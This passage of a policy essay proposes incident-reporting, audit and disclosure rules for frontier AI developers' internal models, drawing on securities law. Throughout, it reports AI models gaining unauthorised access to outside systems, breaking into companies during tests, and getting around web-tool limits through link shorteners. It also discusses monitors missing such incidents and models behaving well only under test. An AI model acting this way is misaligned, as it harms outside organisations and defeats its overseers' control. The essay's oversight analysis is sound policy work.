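One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for even longer than the Medicare breach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January. Anthropic found out in August, at least six months later, so a 72-hour deadline would have made almost no difference. The company's July search had missed the relevant transcripts (the records of what a model did), which came to light only when staff were assembling material for METR, an outside evaluation group.

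A law could deal with this by setting a deadline for finding incidents as well as for reporting them. Developers would record every connection between their agents and outside systems and review the records within, say, 14 days. An incident would count as discovered on the day a competent review would have found it, even if the developer never looked. US health privacy rules already treat a leak of patient records as discovered once the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. With 14 days for review and another 72 hours to give notice, Services Australia would have heard from OpenAI by July 6, 17 days after the breach.

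Anthropic's later search suggests that fourteen days is feasible, despite the amount of material involved. The company first filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged, about 2% of the total. A developer that searched continuously would have far fewer transcripts to review each time. The search would still miss some cases, particularly if the reviewing model had the same blind spots as the model under review.

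### A graded scheme

The scheme below is an inference from the securities rules and the incidents of 2026, and none of the sources proposes it. It matches each kind of leakage to up to four duties. The heaviest, loss of internal status, would give the developer the same public obligations as if it had released the model. Deadlines run from discovery, as defined under the duty to look.

| Kind of leakage | Notice to those affected | Notice to the regulator | Public report | Loss of internal status |
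|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone whose data the unapproved users could see, within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Quarterly totals | Yes, if the developer opens the model to the public. No, if it quickly closes an account it opened by mistake |
| Copies | Through the public report, since the developer cannot know who is at risk | Within 24 hours, on reasonable suspicion | Within 30 days | Yes |
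| Outputs | Users of the product, with the fix | Within 15 days, for a serious fault in work that nobody checked independently | With the fix | Only if the developer keeps shipping unchecked work |
| Actions | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, including for an unapproved connection that did no harm | Within 30 days, with minor cases in quarterly totals | If the model entered an outside system and the developer had failed to contain it |
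| Findings | Whoever maintains the system, within 24 hours | Within 24 hours, if many people depend on the system | When a fix is ready or an official delay expires | No |

A stolen model loses its internal-only status because the developer cannot make it internal again. Publishing what the model can do then helps defenders prepare, and tells the thief little they could not learn by running it. If only a research finding gets out, the model keeps its status, because the model itself has not left the developer and the research may help defenders. Product law would still cover ordinary bugs in a public product.

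For actions, the developer could keep the model's internal status if the lapse was insignificant overall and it had tried in good faith to meet the containment conditions. As with Rule 508, some failures would be too basic to excuse, such as running a hacking test with an open, unmonitored internet connection. Excusing a lapse would affect only the model's status. The victim would still be entitled to notice and compensation, just as the dentist may still be entitled to a refund.

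The scheme gives sensible results for minor incidents. Anthropic's October report describes a group of cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. If no outside system was harmed, those cases would only add to a quarterly total. The false murder tip would require prompt notice to the police and a public report, but the developer would not lose its internal status over one false form.

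It is harsher on the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic acted in good faith, but it had not contained the tests and the models broke into real companies. The internal research model among them would lose its status, even though it stopped once it recognised a real target. Anthropic would then have to publish information about a model it had never offered to anyone. That seems acceptable because the sanction is mostly disclosure, and the company could regain the status for later work if an independent party confirmed that its tests were closed.

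Loss of status would change little for Claude Haiku 4.5, which customers could already use. For models like that, regulation has to rely mostly on the notices.

Public reports do not have to identify victims. In its October report, Anthropic left out the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But it described the kinds of behaviour it had found, which is what other developers and the public mainly need to know.

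The cryptography findings show how an official delay could work. The companies would tell the government and the maintainers of the affected systems at once. An official could then postpone publication, but only for a fixed period, because a government may want to exploit a weakness as well as protect people from it. When the companies published, they could withhold the method but would have to give the date of discovery, which Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed.

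### Would developers stop looking?

A developer that searches carefully will find more incidents and so owe more reports. Anthropic would have had one fewer incident to disclose if it had stopped after its July search. A critic could fairly say that triggers penalise the most conscientious companies, much as a threshold based on dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to test for those abilities.

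The duty to look partly addresses this, since a company that avoided searching would break the law. The law should also penalize late or hidden reports and poor containment, not the number of incidents a company finds. The European Commission already holds that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the law firm doubts whether this will hold in practice. The protection would be more reliable if the statute itself ruled out fines for an incident that a developer found, reported on time and had taken reasonable care to prevent.

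Publicity is harder to neutralise, because newspapers will report that one company had 19 incidents and another three, and readers will conclude that the second is safer. Public reports should therefore include how many runs the developer searched and how. Four break-ins found among 481 million transcripts is a very different result from four found in a small sample, though many readers will still remember only the number of break-ins.

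### Harm that nobody can undo

Duties triggered by a leak also come too late to prevent some harm. Once a thief has published a model's weights, giving notice cannot get them back, and a 24-hour deadline is only slightly better than a 15-day one. The same is true once an attacker has learned of a mathematical weakness. For copies and findings, the law has to rely mainly on containment and confidentiality duties that apply before a leak.

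Notice can still limit further harm. An organisation that knows about an intrusion can change its passwords, and one that knows a model has been stolen can bring forward urgent repairs. Prompt notice to Services Australia could have prevented a second breach, though it could not undo the original one.

Near misses are the best triggers for a duty when the harm would be irreversible, so the scheme includes unapproved connections that did no damage. If the law set the bar too low, notices could overwhelm the regulator. Anthropic's filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which would be too many to use as separate notices. Only a confirmed connection that the developer had not approved should count, and the developer should combine repeated cases with the same cause into one notice.

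### Arguments over what counts

The deadline in Item 1.05 runs from when a company decides that an incident is material, so a company can gain time by taking longer to decide. SB 53 has a similar problem because its deception category requires a "materially increased" risk. Developers would dispute such terms in every difficult case. OpenAI's on-call staff made a judgment of this kind in June, when they let the flagged evaluation continue.

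As in Rule 144, the remedy is to rely on facts that an outsider can check. The developer should have to notify victims and regulators of events such as a model entering a system without permission or an unapproved copy of the weights leaving the company, without first deciding whether the event was important. The regulator would judge that later, when deciding whether the case belonged in a quarterly total or needed its own report, and whether the model should lose its internal status.

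Some cases would still be open to dispute. Before it reached the Medicare portal, OpenAI's agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A failed attempt harms nobody, but the institute would want to know about it so that it could check its defences. The law should explicitly cover serious attempts. It is less clear what to do about an agent that reads a public page more often than the site's terms allow, which is technically unauthorised but hardly warrants a 72-hour notice. Regulators would need to publish examples of such minor cases and update them as new kinds of misbehaviour appear.

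The trade associations' complaint about premature disclosure is also partly valid here, since a developer may still not understand an incident after three days. But the associations object to a public filing that investors can sue over, whereas a first notice to a victim and a regulator can be confidential and brief, giving the date, the system and what the model appears to have done. SB 53 and RAISE already let developers amend their reports. A developer should not face a penalty for an honest mistake in the first notice if it corrects the mistake when it learns more.

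## Audits of what stays private

Developers write their own incident notices, from records that only they hold. Unless an outsider can check those records, the notices are little more reliable than the investment letters that share buyers used to sign. Securities law has the same problem with companies' finances, and it requires very little checking while a company stays private.

### Form D

A company that sells shares under Regulation D must file a short public notice called Form D. The notice names the company and its executives, the exemption the company relies on and the amount it is raising, but includes no financial statements. In the Federal Register (2008), the SEC said that collecting data was an important purpose of the requirement. The SEC's *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice* (2017) puts the deadline at 15 days after the first investor has irrevocably committed to buy. The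 SEC therefore usually learns of an offering after it has begun, and does not review it.

An issuer that fails to file the notice commits a violation but keeps its exemption. According to BCLP, some issuers became careless about the deadline because they saw no real penalty. The SEC eventually brought enforcement actions, arguing that missing notices make it harder to gauge the size of the private market.

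Fraud law applies to every sale of securities, including private ones. An issuer that lies to a single private buyer is liable, though the buyer generally has to prove that the issuer lied knowingly or recklessly. Buyers in a registered offering can sue the issuer over an important false statement in the registration statement without proving either. But fraud law is mostly enforced after investors have paid. Theranos, a blood-testing start-up, raised more than $700 million privately before the SEC charged it with fraud in 2018.

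### From private sales to public companies

Securities law has several options between a private placement and a full public offering. Regulation A, for example, lets smaller companies sell securities to the general public with less disclosure than registration requires. It has two tiers, and only the larger one requires audited accounts.

| Type of sale | Accounts the company must provide | Who checks before the sale |
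|---|---|---|
| Private, to accredited investors only | None | Nobody, unless the buyers insist |
| Private, with some non-accredited buyers | Unaudited up to $20 million, audited above that | Nobody at the SEC |
| Regulation A, Tier 1 (up to $20 million a year) | Unaudited | SEC staff |
| Regulation A, Tier 2 (up to $75 million a year) | Audited | SEC staff |
| Registered public offering | Audited, by a firm that a public board oversees | SEC staff |

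Financial statement requirements used to vary more between exemptions. The SEC (2019) asked for ideas on making its exemptions more consistent, and the amendments that followed aligned the financial statements required for non-accredited investors in private offerings with those required under Regulation A.

Public companies face the strictest checks, largely because of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen had a lot to lose by objecting. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Independent directors, rather than executives, now hire the auditor. The chief executive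 and finance chief must personally certify each annual and quarterly report, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime.

Anthropic is about to join this system. It has filed an S-1, the registration statement for a first public offering, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. An auditor that the oversight board can inspect will check Anthropic's revenue, but in the United States, outsiders check its claims about internal models largely on terms that Anthropic has agreed to.

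### Risk before exposure

Securities law requires more checking when potential buyers are more numerous or more vulnerable. This suits shares because they have no effect until someone buys them.

The same pattern would work badly for AI if "exposure" meant public release, because the weakest checks would apply at the stage when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Checks should instead get stricter with what a model can do and what it can reach. A short notice is enough for a model that sorts expense claims on an isolated computer. A model that can find new software flaws needs someone to check its containment before its first run.

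Developers would object that they train many experimental models and cannot wait for an auditor each time. That is a good reason to audit the company's test environments and monitoring at regular intervals, and to examine individual models only when they are unusually capable. The evaluation group METR (2026) likewise prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to checks timed to a public release.

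A version of Form D would still be useful. After the Hugging Face breach, Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). A one-page notice could list each frontier model in internal use or testing, the date staff first had access and the kinds of outside system it can reach. A regulator would then know which models to ask about, though the notice would not prove that any of them were safe. The penalty for not filing should be heavier than Form D's, since a developer with something to hide would be the most likely to skip it.

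### What a developer should report

A notice establishes only that a model exists. The most practical guide to writing a fuller report comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes a single format that would satisfy SB 53, RAISE and the EU's Code of Practice.

Under this proposal, a developer would write a report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would describe the safeguards and the remaining risks, and argue that the model is safe to deploy. It could usually focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model. The developer would share information about insider threats, such as employees who might misuse a model, mainly with regulators in confidence, because publishing it could help those insiders.

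Requiring an argument is a good idea because a reviewer can challenge a weak step in an argument but can do little with a list of precautions. Requiring the report at internal deployment is also better than waiting for release, though it could still be too late for a model in testing. A focus on the most capable model would have missed Claude Haiku 4.5 and its false murder tip. Someone outside the company has to read the argument sceptically, since its author wants to use the model.

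### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR did this for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The assessment mainly covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 as they were on July 15.

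Anthropic argues that its models probably cannot do much harm covertly, that their known misbehaviour is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. It also considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from customers' use than from its own internal use, even though its legal duties begin mostly at release.

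In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which includes material that Anthropic left out of the public one. They therefore relied on Anthropic's description of its models and monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions.

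Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

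The assessment understandably relied mostly on evidence about capabilities. A model that lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe unnoticed is fairly safe whatever its aims, and testers can watch it fail at hard tasks. Its aims are harder to test because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while being tested. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its assessment.

But the argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous stops working as models improve. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because Anthropic had shared a little extra evidence. By the time the October review appeared, 97 days after the date it assessed, Anthropic had released newer models.

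METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered risks from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An earlier review had a similar result. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The error was small, but METR found it through the kind of routine check that companies tend not to do on evidence in their own favour.

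A financial auditor who thought a company's profit figure was probably right, but that its books could not support it, would not give the accounts a clean opinion. AI audits also need to distinguish between agreeing with a developer's conclusion and finding its evidence adequate. If a law required only that the auditor agree with the developer, METR's October review would count as a pass, although it found serious weaknesses in the evidence.

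### More access and more redactions

METR's access to Anthropic has grown since its first review. METR (2025) saw an unredacted report and a draft internal critique of it, sent written questions and interviewed staff. For a later report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public version left out and received more than two dozen answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the approach to AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October 2026, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

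The public has not always learned more as a result. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied a great deal of private evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could speed up other developers. The October review was published in full, although Anthropic could have vetoed it. Reviewers who see more secrets have more to leave out, which helps explain the difference.

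*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of the effects of selective publication. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but only someone with the private report could see how close that estimate was to two.

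Anthropic has legitimate reasons for secrecy. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. METR's arrangements already limit the harm from this secrecy. METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and in November it published a table describing the evidence it could and could not discuss. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's publications under the terms announced in October, though it can still require some redactions.

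The remaining problem is that the developer decides what to redact. Securities law handles this better. A public company may redact sensitive terms in a contract it files, but only if investors do not need them, and SEC staff can demand the full text. A company preparing to go public can also submit a draft registration statement confidentially, but it must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

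An AI law could combine the two rules. The developer would file the auditor's full report with a regulator and publish a shorter one, and the regulator would settle disputes about redactions. Each redaction would expire after a fixed period unless the developer justified it again. A developer could then hide how it trained a model, but would find it much harder to hide that its monitoring had missed something. This proposal is an inference from the securities rules. Developers already send regulators confidential quarterly summaries under SB 53 and RAISE, but they write the summaries themselves, so these are not an independent check.

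A regulator's archive would also attract thieves. The most dangerous material, such as the method behind an attack on encryption, should stay on the developer's premises, where officials could read it without taking copies.

### Testing the claim that a model stayed inside

In its reviews, METR mostly assesses how dangerous a model is. An auditor checking whether a model has stayed inside its developer would need different evidence. The list below is an inference from the incidents of 2026 and from financial auditing.

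| Evidence | What it can reveal | How to check that it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models and variants, with the date staff first had access | Models the developer has not mentioned | Compare it with computing bills and storage records |
| Access logs | Unapproved users and copies of the weights | Compare accounts with lists of staff and contractors, and look for very large transfers of data |
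| Records of outside connections | Agents acting on other people's systems | Compare the developer's records with its network supplier's |
| Incident files, including alerts that staff dismissed | Warnings that nobody followed up | Re-examine a sample of the dismissed alerts |
| Interviews | Shortcuts and worries that do not appear in any log | Let the auditor choose the staff and speak to them without managers present |

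The last column matters most, because a developer can hand over accurate records and leave out the most important ones. Suppose a developer's chips ran for a total of 200 million hours in a quarter and its inventory accounts for 190 million. The missing 10 million hours are only 5% of the total, but if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they amount to about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a model above the EU's 10^25 threshold. The auditor would have to keep asking until the developer had explained nearly all of its computing.

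Brinsa considers the date when most Anthropic employees could first use a model one of the most valuable facts in METR's November assessment, because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

Records of outside connections are too numerous for an auditor to read in full. If ten of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's later search had contained evidence of a break-in, an auditor who read a random million would have had only a 2% chance of seeing any of them. A better audit would test the developer's own search by planting fake incidents in the records. If the search found all 50 planted incidents, the auditor could be 95% confident that it missed no more than about 6% of similar ones.

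That test works only if the search covers every place transcripts are stored. The AI agent that Anthropic used for its July search missed an entire set of transcripts, and cases planted in other sets would not have exposed the gap. Gathering files for METR exposed it, which suggests that preparing for an audit can be as useful as the audit itself.

The auditor should also test the containment directly. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. The invented assets included goods in warehouses that its auditors had never visited, and the profession soon began requiring auditors to observe the counting of stock. METR relied on records and interviews for its November assessment and did not ask to use the unreleased models. That was reasonable for a study of how fast research was moving, but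 an auditor of containment should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment.

An audit cannot prove that a model has never leaked, since a careful thief might leave no trace. Financial auditors promise "reasonable assurance" rather than certainty, and an AI auditor could likewise report only that it found no sign of a leak and how thoroughly it looked. To judge the model's outputs, the auditor would also need other records, such as evidence of who reviewed the code the model wrote for public products.

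### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is the clearest example of a public body with legal power to do some of this work. It can demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them. The Act allows an evaluation when the documents are not enough to judge whether a developer complies, or when the Office is investigating a serious risk across the EU.

The office's staffing does not match these powers. The Next Web reports that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people, about one for each company that received the office's information requests. By comparison, METR has placed six people in Anthropic alone. Outside experts can help the office, and few of the companies that received requests are at the frontier, but five members of the European Parliament warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

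The AI Office and its outside evaluators have struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission has promised a plan for structured access. A developer could also argue that the Act does not apply to a model used only internally.

Even with access to a model, the office would also need logs and interviews. A test of Mythos could show whether it can break into a server, but not whether it did so last March or whether someone has copied it. The office's power to demand documents may therefore turn out to be more useful than its power to evaluate models.

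### Who chooses the auditor

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR understaffed, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators, have powers that the banks cannot take away.

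Gyges is right about authority. The point about ties is harder to judge, because METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. Still, accountants must avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest, since outsiders cannot tell whether an auditor with ties to a company would have been tougher without them.

Anthropic says evaluators should neither own shares in the company they assess nor depend on it. It has chosen Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to businesses, and the SEC's independence rules would generally forbid an auditor to have such a relationship with its client.

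The usual remedy for auditors who depend on their clients is to stop the client from choosing its auditor. Frontier developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could use the money to appoint auditors for fixed terms. Auditors would then have no reason to please the company in order to be rehired. They would also have a legal right of access that the developer could not withdraw after a bad report.

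However, a rule that excluded everyone with ties to a developer might leave auditors who are independent but easy to mislead. Few people can assess a frontier model well, and many of them have worked at a developer or have friends who do. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests make conflicts of interest less dangerous because a second team can run them and compare the results.

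A small public body could be that second team. The accounting oversight board inspects samples of private firms' audits rather than auditing companies itself, and it can discipline firms whose work is poor. Thirty-six people could not audit every frontier developer, but they could repeat the most important parts of a few audits each year, without telling the auditors in advance which ones.

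## Whether public duties push models to stay inside

Every duty that begins at release gives a developer a reason not to release a model. If audits, notices and reports cost much more for a public model than for an internal one, developers might keep their strongest models inside, where outsiders see least. Duties on public companies may similarly have discouraged firms from listing their shares. More than 8,000 companies had shares listed in the United States in 1996, but about 4,000 did in 2024.

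### Why the number of listed companies halved

The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, blames the cost of public duties for companies staying private. Lawmakers who wrote to him on October 30, 2026 blame the loosening of private-market rules, which lets companies raise so much money privately that they have little reason to list. They point out that nearly 14,000 offerings under Regulation D raised $588 billion in 2009, while more than 34,000 raised nearly $2.4 trillion in 2025. Those figures are consistent with both explanations, because private fundraising would also have grown if heavy public duties had driven companies away.

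Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu tried to measure the cost of the duties. Companies that lobby against a rule may exaggerate its cost, so the three economists looked at what companies did. According to Columbia Business School, they used a method called bunching estimation. Some rules apply only when the shares held by public investors exceed a certain value. A company that finds such a rule expensive will try to stay below that line, mostly by borrowing more. If more companies cluster just below the line than before the rule existed, economists can infer how much they would give up to avoid it.

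The study estimated that the three rules it covered cost companies near the rules' thresholds 1.2–1.8% of their market value, and the median public company 4.3%. But regulatory costs explained only about 7.3% of the fall in initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public. If the number of IPOs had fallen by 300 a year, these costs would account for about 22 of the lost IPOs. Removing every regulatory cost added since 2000 would not have changed the downward trend.

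The method works only for rules with a size threshold, so it could miss the cost of duties that every listed company owes, and the true share may be higher than 7.3%. But for all duties together to explain even half the decline, the unmeasured ones would have to account for almost six times as much of it as the measured ones.

The argument that looser private-market rules contributed to the decline in IPOs rests largely on the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996. Marginal Revolution's *Why firms stay private longer?* (2019) quotes a passage on two of the Act's changes. Private companies no longer had to comply with the securities laws of each new state in which they sold shares. Private funds could also take in more investors before they had to register, disclose their investments regularly and accept limits on borrowing. Ewens and Farre-Mensa argue in *The Deregulation of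 the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* that the Act and other deregulation increased the supply of money to older start-ups, which could then grow to a size that few private companies used to reach. They call the Act one factor among several and do not regard the decline as a market failure, since founders had gained bargaining power and chose to use it to stay private.

Ewens worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. But Chemmanur, He and colleagues (2022) used US Census data on private firms and also found that more plentiful private money helped explain the decline. Their other explanation was that independent public companies had become more sensitive to competition. Neither explanation depends on disclosure rules, so the lawmakers seem to have the better account of the main cause, although public duties probably made some difference.

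### The SEC's proposals

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed to lighten public duties in two ways. *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*, by Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg, describes the first, which would let newly public companies use a short registration form for further share sales immediately instead of after a year. The SEC would also drop the requirement that public investors hold at least $75 million of a company's shares before the company can use the form freely. It estimates that about 1,127 more companies would qualify and would save $388,106 per filing. The SEC reasons that investors can now find any company's filings online. Juarez and colleagues find this persuasive but note that new public companies are still learning to report, so the one-year wait may protect investors.

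The second proposal would reduce what many companies must disclose. The law professor George Georgiev calculates that about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analysed would by default owe only limited disclosure and would not need an auditor to attest to their internal financial controls. In a comment letter, Georgiev (2026) supports simpler categories but objects that Congress meant lighter treatment to help new companies temporarily. Under the proposal, a company could keep the lighter treatment as long as it stayed below the new size limits.

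The lawmakers want the SEC to withdraw these proposals. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) also criticises the SEC's half-yearly reporting plan for overstating the benefits and understating the harms.

Meanwhile, the SEC is trying to make private markets easier to enter. It has asked about new ways to become an accredited investor, and on September 30 it proposed letting advisers to more regulated funds charge performance fees, as private funds do. It expects these advisers would then be more likely to offer private investments through funds that ordinary people can buy. If plentiful private money caused most of the decline in listings, these changes would work against the May proposals by giving companies even more reason to stay private.

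### What a developer gives up by not releasing

The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks. A company that raises enough money privately no longer needs the public's money, whereas a developer can release a model and still use it internally. A developer that withholds a model avoids some duties and makes the model harder for rivals to imitate, but gives up whatever customers would have paid.

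A developer that keeps a model inside can give up a lot of revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. Suppose a new model would raise this by 10% for 180 days, until a successor replaced it. Releasing it at once would bring in about $3.3 billion. A 30-day government review would cost the company about $550 million of that, but release would still bring in about $2.7 billion. The review would stop the release only if the model's commercial life were about a month.

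Paperwork matters even less to a company of this size. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that bringing some AI systems into line with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000. Anthropic took in that much in less than five minutes. The duties on frontier models surely cost more, but even a hundred times as much would be less than half a day's revenue. So duties at release would mainly deter developers from releasing models with little commercial value or a short life, not their main products.

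Developers could have more reason to keep models inside as internal use becomes more valuable. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's registration statement, using AI to build better AI is the core of the company's business plan. Chips that serve customers cannot run research at the same time. A developer short of computing power might therefore decide that a new model is worth more in its own laboratory, and even modest duties at release could then be enough to persuade it not to release the model.

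A developer can also earn money from a model without giving anyone access to it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some people would like the companies to keep their strongest models inside and sell products for business, science and mathematics instead. Outsiders would then receive the model's outputs while the developer argued that it had never released the model.

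Plentiful capital also makes waiting easier, as it did for private companies. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its IPO, according to Mowshowitz. The offering in November raised another $81 billion, a record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). New shareholders will probably want products to sell, but their power is limited. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. It also commits Anthropic to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

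### Why developers held models back in 2026

The best evidence that public duties discourage release comes from June. The executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary government review before release. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) describes how Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and received the export control order three days later. After that, any developer had to consider that the government might undo a release that had already been announced. Investors and executives complained about such case-by-case decisions in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

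A developer can plan for a 30-day review more easily than for a withdrawal at an unknown time, so uncertainty may be a stronger reason to keep a model inside than the duties themselves. But keeping a model inside would not have fully shielded it from the June export control order, which also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

The timing of other decisions suggests that developers also hold models back for reasons other than public duties. Anthropic declined to make Mythos Preview generally available in April, almost two months before the executive order. It had also delayed its first version of Claude by about six months, before ChatGPT or any of the AI laws described above existed. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race, and that the delay had "real commercial consequences".

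Safety was also the stated reason for delays in the second half of 2026. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of possible critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but released it after restricting its most dangerous capabilities. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety measures could keep up. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The training delay is especially hard to explain as a way to avoid public duties, because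 it also delays the company's internal use of the model.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This suggests that investors did not object, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and they may have been reacting to something else.

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Others say the companies should stop training new models. Mills does not report avoiding regulation as one of their reasons.

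Developers are unlikely to admit that they keep a model internal to avoid public duties, and a company doing so could say that it was being careful. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the EU's AI Act, but they wrote in 2025, when companies had barely begun to respond to it. They expect companies to use the Act's exemptions in ways that follow its wording but defeat its purpose. One precedent they cite is whaling, where Japan used an exemption for scientific research to kill about 330 whales a year.

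So far, safety worries and ordinary research practice explain the withheld models better than public duties do. But public duties still give developers an incentive to keep models internal, and that incentive will grow if governments add duties at release but not for internal use.

It would also push models in a dangerous direction. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, which matters a great deal if the model can find software flaws. But it does not prevent the model from being stolen or escaping a test, and an unreleased model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. If employees are right that their companies cannot control the strongest models, keeping those models internal does not solve that problem and gives outsiders fewer chances to notice it.

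### Three ways to reduce the incentive

A developer deciding whether to release a model will consider the difference between the duties it would owe in each case. Suppose it pays $20 million a year to meet its duties for an internal model and would pay $100 million a year once the model is public, so release adds $80 million a year. These figures are invented, and the comparison is an inference that none of the sources makes. A legislature could narrow the difference by lightening duties at release, raising duties on internal use, or attaching the duties to the developer regardless of what it releases.

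| Approach | Cost if the model stays inside | Cost if released | Extra cost of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties mostly at release | $20 million | $100 million | $80 million |
| Lighter duties at release | $20 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| Heavier duties on internal use | $80 million | $100 million | $20 million |
| The same duties on the developer either way | $100 million | $100 million | None |

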